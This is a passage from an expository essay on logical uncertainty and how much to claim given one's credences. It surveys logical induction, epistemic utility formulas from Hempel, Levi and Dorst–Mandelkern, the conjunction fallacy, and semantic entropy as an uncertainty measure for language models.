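For each fixed depth k, a computer can check an argument of length n in a time that grows at most like n to the power 2k + 2. Doubling the length multiplies this limit by 4 at depth 0, 16 at depth 1 and 64 at depth 2. Each increase in depth allows more inferences, and all the depths together make up classical propositional logic. A reasoner with limited time could therefore be said to have the information available at depth 1, for example, but not the additional information available at depth 2.

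This explains how a valid inference can be informative, but the depth of an inference does not show whether a particular reasoner has made it. A computer circuit that multiplies 17 by 19 can be written out as a set of claims about which wires are on. Once the inputs are fixed, working out the result takes many steps but no assumptions, so it has depth 0 even though the promoter hasn't done it. The approach also has no credences. A conclusion is either available at a given depth or not, so the approach cannot express a 6 percent chance that a divisibility claim is true.

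### Credences as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses credences and allows them to be incoherent as long as the reasoner improves over time. Its model is a market in which, each day, the reasoner's credence in a sentence is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems.

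A trader is a program that takes all the prices so far as input and outputs what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some power of the number of the day. A trader's shares are valued under every assignment of true and false that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

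At the promoter's credences, a trader can sell a share in "323" for 50 cents and buy one in "a multiple of 17" for 6 cents, which leaves it with 44 cents. Until the prover publishes the entailment, its theorems don't rule out that the number of tickets is 323 but not a multiple of 17, in which case the trader would owe a dollar and be down 56 cents. Publishing the entailment rules out that case, so the trader is then up by at least 44 cents. If the promoter never changed these prices, the trader could repeat the trade every day and gain without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to correct this mistake eventually, though it can make it at first.

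It is not obvious that such a reasoner can exist, because its prices must take account of traders who react to them. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to change continuously with prices, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Their algorithm gives each trader a limited budget, combines more and more traders into one large trader, and searches for prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing.

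They prove that each sentence's price converges to a limit, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, and every sentence that the theory refutes has a limiting price of 0. If the theory proves that A implies B, A's limiting price is no higher than B's. Sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

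Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee. A reasoner could be certain that a program will output 0 and also certain that it will output 1 until the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that a logical inductor learns patterns before it sees the proofs. Suppose a fast program can write down one pair of sentences a day, and in each pair the first entails the second. Any amount by which the first sentence's price exceeds the second's on that day then shrinks towards zero as the days pass, even if the proofs take far longer to find. Similarly, if nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

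Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently, since it has to run ever more traders, and it cannot direct its computation toward particular questions. There is also no useful bound on how long its guarantees take to hold. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence, how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of it. The probability of an unprovable sentence never gets arbitrarily close to 1, so such a program could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible.

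The criterion also does not apply to credences at a single moment. A logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its prices on finitely many days, so a developer cannot use the criterion to tell whether a model's credences today are reasonable, however incoherent they are.

### Entropy before the reasoning is finished

The patterns that are really possible are "323", "another multiple of 17" and "not a multiple of 17". The entropy of the promoter's credences over these patterns is undefined, as it is for other incoherent credences, because the second pattern would need a probability of −0.44.

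The promoter, however, has not ruled out that the tickets number 323 and are not a multiple of 17. If we include this fourth pattern, and the promoter considers 323 no more likely than any other number to be divisible by 17, the credences are those in the third column of the table. The last two columns show two ways to correct them, with rounded figures:

| Tickets | Multiple of 17? | Before | Credence in 323 kept | Impossible pattern deleted, rest rescaled |
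|---|---|---|---|---|
| 323 | yes | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 323 | no | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Another number | yes | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Another number | no | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Entropy (bits) | | 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.62 |

Of the 1.33 bits, one bit is doubt about whether 323 people bought tickets, and 0.33 bits are doubt about divisibility by 17. Doing the multiplication should remove only the doubt about whether 323 is divisible by 17, which is half of the 0.33 bits because 323 has a credence of 0.5. That leaves 1.16 bits and raises the credence in "a multiple of 17" to 0.53.

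Deleting the impossible pattern and rescaling the rest lowers the credence in "323" from 0.5 to 0.06. Although this looks like an ordinary update on evidence, it can't be right, because multiplying 17 by 19 provides no evidence about ticket sales.

But the same two credences could have arisen differently. Suppose an usher had told the promoter that the audience almost certainly did not fill 17 equal rows, and the promoter had not realized that this counts against 323. Then the credence of 0.06 would be well informed, and the credence in "323" should fall to 0.06 or lower. A developer who sees only that a model reports 0.5 and 0.06 cannot tell which number to correct, and the entropy depends on which one is corrected.

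Reasoning can also increase entropy. Suppose the promoter knows that either 323 or 340 people came, and considers the two equally likely before learning that the audience exactly filled 17 equal rows. If the promoter then wrongly thinks that 323 is not divisible by 17, they will be certain of 340, with an entropy of zero. When they do the multiplication, they will find that both numbers fit, and the entropy will rise to 1 bit. So when a model works through a problem before answering, a rise or fall in its entropy doesn't show whether its reasoning was good.

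## How much to claim, given what one believes

A model with coherent credences still has to decide which claim to make. If it always chose the most probable claim, it could always say "Europe", the tautology. If it always chose the claim with the most content, it would assert a contradiction. Excluding contradictions doesn't help much, because "Kyiv" and "Warsaw" have the same content (cont), although the model gives one a credence of 0.5 and the other 0.1.

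Setting a minimum credence doesn't work either. Dorst and Mandelkern point out that if "Yale" is a fine guess about Latif's law school at 38 percent, the minimum can't be above 38 percent. "Yale or Stanford", at 58 percent, should then be fine too, but it sounds odd. In *Experimenting With Guesses*, Quillien (2025) describes a horse race in which Ajax has a 40 percent chance of winning, Benji 38 percent and Ember 1 percent. "Ajax or Ember" is a terrible guess, even though it is slightly more probable than "Ajax".

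The philosopher William James gave two commands about belief, which *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) quotes as "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" A person who cared only about avoiding error could always give a broad answer such as "Europe". Later philosophers have treated the conflict between the two commands as a decision problem. They give each claim an epistemic utility, which is the value of accepting it if it is true and if it is false, and recommend the claim with the highest expected utility.

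### Hempel: content as gain or loss

Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, introduced the term epistemic utility. He proposed that someone who accepts a true claim gains its content, and someone who accepts a false claim loses the same amount. Only content that goes beyond what the person already accepts counts, and suspending judgement is worth 0. With the model's credence P as the probability, the expected value of a claim is

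P × cont − (1 − P) × cont = cont × (2P − 1).

If the four cities have equal logical probabilities, "Kyiv" gets 0.75 × 0 = 0, "Kyiv or Odesa" gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and "Ukraine" gets 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. "Europe" gets 0 because it has no content. A contradiction gets −1, the lowest possible value, because it has the most content and is certain to be false.

Hempel applied the formula to one claim at a time, instead of comparing claims like this. A scientist could accept the claim, reject it or leave it open. The amount of content does not affect that choice, because the expected value of accepting a claim is positive whenever P is above one half. By this formula, scientists should accept every claim that is more likely true than false, a rule Hempel called "far too liberal".

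Another problem with using the formula to compare claims is that padding a claim with an unrelated one can raise its value. Suppose the model is 99 percent sure that it is cold in London today, and this claim has a logical probability of 0.5 and is independent of the birthplace. "Kyiv or Odesa, and it's cold in London today" has a credence of 0.79 and a cont of 0.75, so its value is 0.44, compared with 0.3 for "Kyiv or Odesa".

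### Levi: a degree of boldness

Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, avoided padding in *Gambling with Truth* (1967) by starting from a question. The options are the alternatives that the question leaves open and every "or" combination of them, so the weather in London never comes up. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, derives Levi's formula from a weighted average of credence and content. If credence has weight a and the claim's logical probability is M, the average is

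a × P + (1 − a) × (1 − M).

Dividing this by a and then subtracting (1 − a)/a does not change which claims rank higher, and leaves

P − qM, where q = (1 − a)/a.

Levi interprets q as a degree of boldness. At q = 0 only credence counts, so no answer scores higher than "Europe". At q = 1 credence and content have equal weight, and "Kyiv" scores 0.25, "Kyiv or Odesa" 0.3 and "Ukraine" 0.15.

Since P and M both add up over the cities, we can decide about each city separately. Leaving a city open adds its credence to the value and subtracts q × 0.25. Lviv and Warsaw each have a credence of 0.1, so they are worth leaving open only if q is below 0.4. Odesa is worth leaving open if q is below 1.2. The best claim is therefore "Europe" for a cautious reasoner (q below 0.4), "Kyiv or Odesa" for a bolder one (q between 0.4 and 1.2), and "Kyiv" only if q is above 1.2.

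But Levi does not allow q to be above 1. The tautology has a value of 1 − q and the contradiction always has a value of 0, so if q were above 1, contradicting oneself would be better than suspending judgement. In the birthplace example, the contradiction would have a higher value than every other claim if q were above 2. With Levi's limit, a model that gives Kyiv 0.5 and Odesa 0.3 can never answer only "Kyiv".

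Levi's earlier theory, which resembled Hempel's, only let one accept a single alternative or suspend judgement completely. With q = 1, the best choice would then have been "Kyiv", because "Kyiv or Odesa" was not an option. Olsson agrees that "Kyiv or Odesa" should be an option, but denies that it answers the question, because someone who wants to know where the musician was born will keep looking after hearing it. He thinks it answers a more modest question about the strongest conclusion the evidence currently supports.

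### Dorst and Mandelkern: multiplying by informativeness

Dorst and Mandelkern also start from a question, and measure how informative an answer is by the share of the alternatives it rules out. A false answer is worth 0 and a true one is worth J to the power of that share, so the expected value is

P × J^share.

The number J, named after James, is at least 1. It represents how much more valuable a true answer is when it is as informative as possible than when it rules out nothing. The table compares the three formulas:

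| Claim | Credence P | cont × (2P − 1) | P − M (q = 1) | P × J^share (J = 4) | P × J^share (J = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 2.81 |
| Kyiv or Odesa | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 2.53 |
| Ukraine | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.27 | 1.60 |
| Europe (tautology) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contradiction | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Kyiv or Odesa" is the best guess when J is between 1.60 and 6.55, and "Kyiv" is best above that. For Latif's law school, "Yale" is the best guess only when J exceeds 10.25.

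Dorst and Mandelkern prove that the best guess never includes an alternative while leaving out a more probable one. Swapping the less probable alternative for the more probable one would make the guess more likely to be true while ruling out just as many alternatives. This explains why "Ajax or Ember" is a bad guess when Benji is in the race. Adding an irrelevant claim also makes a guess worse, because "Kyiv, and it's cold in London today" rules out no more cities than "Kyiv" and is less probable. These results don't depend on the exact formula, and Dorst and Mandelkern acknowledge that many other formulas would have most of the same consequences. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, propose a different account of which guesses are acceptable.

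### What happens to the contradiction

The three formulas give contradictions different values because they treat false claims differently. Suppose the musician was born in Warsaw. By Hempel's formula, the model loses 0.75 if it says "Kyiv" and only 0.25 if it says "Ukraine". Levi's formula amounts to giving a true claim 1 − qM and a false one −qM, so at q = 1 the model loses 0.25 by saying "Kyiv" and 0.75 by saying "Ukraine". A contradiction is the most specific falsehood, so it gets the largest penalty under Hempel's formula and the smallest under Levi's. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula treats all errors as equally bad.

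Dorst and Mandelkern object that Levi's formula can rank a contradiction above claims that might be true. At q = 1, "Warsaw" has a value of −0.15, so the contradiction "Kyiv, and not in Ukraine" ranks above it. This would matter to a developer who wanted to rank all of a model's answers, but not to someone who only wants the best claim.

None of the three formulas would make a coherent model assert a contradiction, as long as q is at most 1. The paradox about content remains, since a contradiction excludes the most possibilities. Its credence of 0 rules it out as an answer, but a real model might not notice that a claim is contradictory. "Kyiv, on the Black Sea coast" is true in none of the four possibilities, because Kyiv is far inland. If a model gave this claim a credence of 0.3 and a developer correctly worked out that it excludes every city, the claim's value at J = 10 would be 3.0,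 higher than any other in the table.

### The weight is a choice

The model's credences don't determine q or J. Olsson gives the example of a liquid that will turn red, white or blue, with credences of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The best claim is "red" at q = 0.3 and "red or white" at q = 0.2. Two people who use these different values of q can therefore accept different claims even if they agree on all the probabilities.

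*Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction* (Hempel, 1981) recounts a debate among philosophers of science about whether accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists need stronger evidence to accept that a drug is safe than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug is worse. Hempel illustrates this with a batch of tablets that is 75 percent likely to be safe and effective. If accepting the batch is worth 200 when the tablets are good and −1,000 when they are not, the expected value is 150 − 250 = −100, so the company should not sell them.

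Richard Jeffrey replied that the same tablets might be for a sick child or a sick pet, so no single level of evidence is enough for every use. He concluded that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, without accepting hypotheses at all. Hempel thought this went too far. Physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without a probability, and scientists must accept some statements as evidence before they can calculate any probabilities. He suggested that pure science has its own values, such as truth, content and simplicity, which don't depend on any particular use.

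That would explain why the weight need not change with every practical decision, but not what the weight should be. Dorst and Mandelkern let J vary even between two questions that the same person answers in one conversation. Each of "Europe", "Kyiv or Odesa" and "Kyiv" is the best answer for some value of J, so their theory rules out bad guesses but does not determine how specific a good one should be. Anyone who uses such a formula to train or test a language model has to choose the weight.

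They do suggest that people tend to pick a value of J at which one guess clearly beats the others. In the birthplace example, that guess is "Kyiv", whose value can be up to 1.67 times that of the next best answer. For "Kyiv or Odesa" the highest ratio is 1.19. "Ukraine" can never do better than a tie, because "Kyiv, Odesa or Warsaw" rules out just as many cities and is equally probable. Yet "Ukraine" is much more natural to say. The theory can explain this only if the speaker is answering a different question, such as "which country?"

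### When accepted claims conflict

Suppose a second model gives each of the four cities a credence of 0.25. Its credence in each of "not Kyiv", "not Odesa", "not Lviv" and "not Warsaw" is then 0.75. If the model applies Hempel's rule to each claim separately, it accepts all four. Together they leave the musician with no birthplace, which is the same contradiction that scored −1 as a single claim.

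This is a small version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg first formulated. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is almost certain to lose. If a high probability is enough to accept a claim, we should accept that each ticket will lose, even though we know that one will win. Raising the required probability does not help, because in a large enough lottery each ticket's chance of losing will still exceed it. Hempel later acknowledged that his rule leads to this paradox.

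Kyburg's answer was to accept each separate claim but not their conjunction. Olsson (2006), in *Levi and the Lottery*, objects that anyone who does this knowingly is certain to have accepted something false. He also discusses a proposal by Luc Bovens and James Hawthorne, who treat a belief as merely a claim with a high credence. On their view, a person can reasonably believe that each ticket will lose and also that one will win, because they may still have some doubt about each claim. Olsson replies that there is then no reason to distinguish beliefs from other claims, since nobody goes on to treat them as settled.

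Levi's answer depends on the question. If it is "which ticket will win?", the claim that the winner is among k of the n tickets has a value of

k/n − q × k/n = (1 − q) × k/n.

For any q below 1, this is highest when k = n, so we should accept only that some ticket will win. If the question is "will ticket 1 win or not?", the best answer is "it will lose" unless q is tiny. The same is true of every other ticket, but Levi forbids accepting answers to different questions all at once.

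Olsson defends this restriction and says we can still accept the answers one by one. Each time we rule out a ticket, the chance that any remaining ticket will lose goes down. If we require a probability of 0.99, we have to stop when 99 tickets are left, because each then has a 98/99 chance of losing. This avoids the contradiction, but we would believe that the winning ticket is among the last 99, which had a probability of only about 1 in 10,000 at the start. Ruling out the tickets in a different order would also have left us with a different 99.

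An answer with many claims can be likely to contain an error even when the claims don't contradict each other. If a language model makes twenty independent claims and is 95 percent sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is only 36 percent. A rule applied to each claim separately would allow the whole answer.

### How the question changes the answer

If someone asks which country the musician was born in, there are two alternatives instead of four. "Ukraine" then has a logical probability of 0.5, so both Hempel's formula and Levi's with q = 1 give it 0.4, more than they give any other answer. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula also ranks it first for any J above 1.23. This seems right, because "Kyiv or Odesa" would be a strange reply to a question about countries.

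Other changes are harder to defend. Suppose the question distinguishes the ten districts of Kyiv, and the model's credence in each is 0.05. There are now 13 alternatives, so with equal weights each has a logical probability of 0.077. At q = 1, Levi's rule excludes every alternative with a credence below 0.077, so it excludes all ten districts. The best claim is then "Odesa, Lviv or Warsaw", which rules out Kyiv as the musician's birthplace even though Kyiv still has the highest credence of any city. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives the same result at J = 4.

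Levi can avoid this by giving the ten districts together the same weight as each other city, since his formula does not require equal weights. Dorst and Mandelkern count alternatives, so they would have to say that nobody was asking about the districts. That is often plausible in a conversation, where people can tell what the other person wants to know. A developer who uses the formula to choose a model's answers has to list the alternatives first, and a careless list can change the answer.

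### Were the students guessing about Linda?

Dorst and Mandelkern use their formula to explain why people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Whether Linda is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist make four alternatives. The longer statement rules out three of them and the shorter one rules out two. So the longer statement is the better guess when

P(both) × J^(3/4) > P(bank teller) × J^(1/2),

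which means that the probability of her being a feminist, if she is a bank teller, is greater than 1/J^(1/4). If that probability is 0.8, any J above 2.44 is enough. The same inequality determines when "Kyiv" beats "Kyiv or Odesa". The probability of Kyiv given "Kyiv or Odesa" is 0.625, which is why J has to exceed 6.55.

Tversky and Kahneman considered an explanation of this kind, but thought it unlikely that people asked about probability would rate informativeness instead. Their own explanation was that people judge resemblance. *A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability* (2014) reports that, in support of this, they found a correlation of 0.98 between people's average rankings for probability and for resemblance.

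But people also make the error when the two parts of a statement are unrelated. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a 1986 study by Yates and Carlson, in which 56 percent of people made it about a statement that combined a tax increase in Michigan with an Academy Award for the actress Bo Derek. Resemblance does not easily explain that result. In another study, Tentori and Crupi asked about a man called Mark who had bought some of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The more tickets he had, the more often people ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist". The guessing account predicts this, because with each extra ticket, adding the second claim lowers the statement's probability by less.

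*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) predicts the same pattern without assuming that people guess. On this account, people reason correctly about probability, but their estimates vary randomly. The closer the two probabilities are, the more often this variation reverses their order. The lottery study therefore fits both accounts. However, random variation alone doesn't easily explain the Linda result. If it affects both estimates in the same way, it should reverse their order at most about half the time, but 85 percent of people chose the longer statement.

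Dorst and Mandelkern also point out that people make the error less often when they estimate how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Any number is a complete answer to either question, so neither answer is more informative than the other. But counting people may also make it easier to see that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

People may make this error because they misunderstand the words "probable" or "and". *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011) cites a study by Tentori and colleagues as evidence that ambiguity in the word "likely" cannot explain the error. This evidence counts against the strongest version of the guessing account, on which "likely" can literally mean "a good guess". Dorst and Mandelkern leave that version open but don't rely on it. Their main claim is that people find it hard to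 separate how likely a claim is from how good a guess it is.

Bets are a better test than questions about what is likely, because a bet pays the same however informative the winning claim is. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes a study by Charness and colleagues in which a financial incentive reduced the error rate from 58 to 33 percent. We would expect this drop if some people had been guessing and switched to judging probability once they could earn money. The remaining third still chose the less probable statement when it could cost them money, which was a mistake in a bet even if they chose it because it was the better guess.

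## Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning

Any formula for choosing a claim requires the model's credences. One way to estimate them is to ask the model the same question many times and see how much its answers vary, but some of the variation is only in wording. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give the example of a model that sometimes answers "France's capital is Paris" and sometimes "Paris is France's capital". This difference in wording raises the entropy over sentences, even though it doesn't reflect doubt about the answer. Kuhn and his colleagues proposed computing entropy over meanings instead, which they called semantic entropy.

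The developer first samples several answers to one question. A second, much smaller model then compares them in pairs. This is a language-inference classifier, which reads two texts and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. The classifier reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement that could entail anything. Finally, a program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and applies Shannon's formula to the totals:

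p(group) = sum of p(answer) over the answers in the group

semantic entropy = −sum of p(group) × log p(group) over the groups.

The program sees only the groups that turn up in the sample, so it has to estimate the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues do this by averaging −log p(group) with equal weight for every group. They call the estimate unbiased, but it is not. If a model gives two meanings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is 1.74 bits once both have turned up, while the entropy is 0.47 bits. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* describes later versions that give the groups different weights. One of them, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, weights each group by its share of the sampled answers, so a group with four answers out of ten gets a weight of 0.4. This version works without access to the model's probabilities.

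### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models that are far weaker than today's. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory, and CoQA, which provides a paragraph to read. They sampled ten answers to each question.

They scored each measure by its AUROC, or AUC for short. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, gave these results:

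| Measure | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Entropy over sentences, corrected for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of groups | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy did best, but only slightly better than length-corrected entropy over sentences. On TriviaQA, just counting the groups worked almost as well. The model's ten answers fell into 3.9 groups on average when it got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right.

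The classifier agreed with human labels in 93 percent of 300 cases on TriviaQA and about 95 percent on CoQA. But TriviaQA was a favourable test because the answers could not differ much in length or detail. Its reference answers are mostly single words or short phrases, and the prompt included ten examples in that style.

### Ten answers about the birthplace

Suppose the model in the birthplace example answers "Kyiv" four times, "Ukraine" three times, "Odesa" twice and "Warsaw" once. "Kyiv" entails "Ukraine", but "Ukraine" does not entail "Kyiv", so they go into different groups. There are four groups, and the semantic entropy is

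0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits.

The maximum for four groups is 2 bits, so this entropy makes the model look very unsure, even though nine of the ten answers imply that the musician was born in Ukraine. The entropy over the two countries is only 0.47 bits.

Grouping answers by equivalence removes differences in wording, but it does not make the groups mutually exclusive. If the musician was born in Kyiv, two of the four groups are correct. The 1.85 bits therefore measure how hard it is to predict the model's next answer, not how unsure the model is about the birthplace.

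We can work out the difference if we assume that the model picks a city each time and then names either the city or its country. Suppose the three "Ukraine" answers came from one pick each of Kyiv, Odesa and Lviv. The picks then match the credences in the original example, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, whose entropy is 1.69 bits. Semantic entropy leaves out 0.48 bits of this, the uncertainty about which city was picked when the answer is "Ukraine". It adds 0.64 bits for the variation between naming the city and naming the country, which gives 1.69 − 0.48 + 0.64 = 1.85 bits. But other picks could have produced the same ten answers, with an entropy over the cities anywhere from 1.16 to 1.86 bits.

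The two errors nearly cancel in this example, but they don't always. A model that is certain the answer is Kyiv, and answers "Kyiv" six times and "Ukraine" four times, has a semantic entropy of 0.97 bits. So does a model that answers "Kyiv" six times and "Odesa" four times, although its answers contradict each other. Joint entropy over patterns of truth values would distinguish the two models, but it requires credences, and the developer has only counts of answers.

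### Why looser grouping does not help

Grouping two answers whenever either one entails the other would not fix this, because the rule does not produce consistent groups. It would put "Kyiv" with "Ukraine" and "Odesa" with "Ukraine", but "Kyiv" and "Odesa" exclude each other.

Equivalence does not have this problem. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Kuhn and colleagues' program relies on this to save time by comparing each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. With the looser rule, the result depends on which of the nine Ukrainian answers the program reads first:

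| First Ukrainian answer | Group sizes | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 9, 1 | 0.47 |
| Kyiv | 7, 2, 1 | 1.16 |
| Odesa | 5, 4, 1 | 1.36 |

If the order is random, the same ten answers give 0.47 bits a third of the time, 1.16 bits four ninths of the time and 1.36 bits two ninths of the time.

The developer could make the grouping independent of order by merging all answers that a chain of entailments connects. But a vague answer can then put contradictory answers in the same group. Without the three "Ukraine" answers, the other seven form three groups with an entropy of 1.38 bits. Adding a single "Ukraine" merges "Kyiv" with "Odesa" and lowers the entropy to 0.54 bits. Adding "Europe" as well would merge all the answers into one group, with an entropy of zero.

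Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups can also depend on the order of comparison, because the classifier sometimes accepts answers that are not quite equivalent. They found that this rarely mattered in practice. A better classifier would reduce this dependence, but not under the looser rule, where it comes from entailment itself.

### Long and short answers

Strict grouping also separates answers that differ only in how much detail they add. This is why the pairs of short and long correct answers in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* scored only 0.291 for mutual entailment. The paper proposes testing instead for factual equivalence, which holds when two answers give the same fact in reply to the question.

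To apply it, the paper trains an encoder, a model that turns a question and an answer into a list of numbers, so that a program can compute how similar two answers are. Each training example contains a question, two correct answers and one incorrect answer. Training makes the lists for the correct answers more similar to each other and less similar to the list for the incorrect one. The trained encoder gave the pairs of short and long answers an average similarity of 0.801.

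An entailment probability and a similarity score are on different scales, so the gap between 0.291 and 0.801 proves little by itself. An encoder that gave every pair of answers a high similarity score could score even higher. But the paper also tested pairs that differed only in the crucial fact, such as whether Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species*. Training lowered the encoder's average similarity score for these pairs from 0.91 to 0.45.

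Replacing the classifier with the encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 across 18 combinations of models and datasets. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.58 to 0.84. Kuhn and colleagues had reported 0.83 on the same dataset, far above the 0.58 here, but these models were free to answer at any length. The gains from changing the encoder are good evidence that much of the weakness came from the grouping method rather than the entropy formula.

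Factual equivalence does not solve the problem with "Kyiv" and "Ukraine", because the training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent. If "Ukraine" counts as correct, it belongs only with the city where the musician was born, which could be Kyiv or Odesa. The encoder has to score these pairs without information about her birthplace, so no scores can be right in both cases.

The developer also has to choose how similar two answers must be to share a group. The paper used a cutoff of 0.5. For the version that counts answers, raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.75. A cutoff can bring back the dependence on order, because A can be similar enough to B, and B to C, without A being similar enough to C.

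### When the judge of equivalence makes mistakes

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, study how well any method could estimate semantic entropy when the judge that compares answers is unreliable. They assume that any two answers either share a meaning or don't. The judge labels a pair "same" with probability q if the meanings differ and q + Δ if they match, and the developer knows both q and Δ.

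A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them without knowing which labels are wrong. Suppose a model's meanings have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so two random answers share a meaning 30 percent of the time. A judge with q = 0.1 and Δ = 0.6 will label 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 28 percent of pairs "same" on average. The developer can recover the 30 percent by subtracting 0.1 from 0.28 and dividing by 0.6. The logical entropy is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

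Shannon entropy takes more work. The developer also needs the probability that three answers share a meaning, that four do, and so on up to K, the largest possible number of meanings. Yu and Liu estimate these probabilities by multiplying corrected labels from several pairs, which also multiplies the noise. For weak judges, the accuracy depends on

N = n^K × Δ^(2K−2),

where n is the number of answers. They prove that the estimate can become arbitrarily accurate only if N grows without limit.

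Rare meanings make this harder because entropy changes very quickly near a probability of zero. Moving from complete certainty to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 adds 0.08 bits, while moving from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.49 removes only 0.0003 bits. When no meaning is rare, N has to quadruple to halve the typical error. N has to grow 16-fold when two meanings can be rare, and 256-fold when four can be. With five possible meanings and the same judge, increasing N 256-fold takes about three times as many answers.

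Real judges probably confuse some meanings more often than others. In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) allow for this when there are three meanings. For some judges, they find two sets of probabilities that have different entropies but that the estimator can distinguish only by combining labels from five answers at a time. If such a judge is too weak for the number of answers, no method can reliably estimate the entropy, even when the developer knows every error rate.

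These theorems concern judges barely better than chance, but the classifier in the original experiments was much better than that on short answers. They also assume that the meanings are separate alternatives. Even with a perfect judge of equivalence, the semantic entropy of the ten answers about the musician would still be 1.85 bits.

### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy can flag an error only if the model's answers vary. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for the three other models. Their explanation is that models assert misconceptions confidently, so a measure computed from the outputs reflects what the model believes rather than whether it is right.

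Cho and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on Qwen2-7B's internal activations, using answers labelled correct or incorrect, and it reached 0.94. That comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of question. For most models, classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on other datasets.

Some models also repeat their errors more often than others. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled five answers per question from models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Gemma3-1B gave nearly the same answer every time, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero even though it got 35 to 60 percent of the questions wrong, depending on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered one multiple-choice question with D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Each test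 used at most 50 questions, so the accuracy figures are rough.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that most uncertainty measures for language models are just unsupervised clustering. Clustering can show that data points lie close together, but not that the group corresponds to anything real. Likewise, semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers agree, which doesn't establish that they are true.

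This is plainly correct about semantic entropy. Chen and colleagues extend it less convincingly to methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true, because their main evidence is a plot in which the model's internal states form clusters. They do show that semantic entropy and this self-assessment disagree. Of the questions that at least one method ranked in its most uncertain 10 percent, only 8 percent were ranked there by both.

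They also consider the objection that uncertainty is about belief, so a good measure should indicate high confidence when a model is confidently wrong. They reply that such a measure does little to prevent harm. But the objection is right about what a measure of uncertainty should do, since a model can be certain and still be wrong. Developers who want to catch errors also need to check answers against outside evidence. The objection does depend on the assumption that a model's samples reflect what it believes.

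### From samples to credences

Semantic entropy can be read as a model's uncertainty only if we assume that the frequencies of its answers match its credences. Since every "Kyiv" answer also supports "Ukraine", this assumption has to apply to the frequencies of the cities underlying the answers, and the developer cannot always see those cities.

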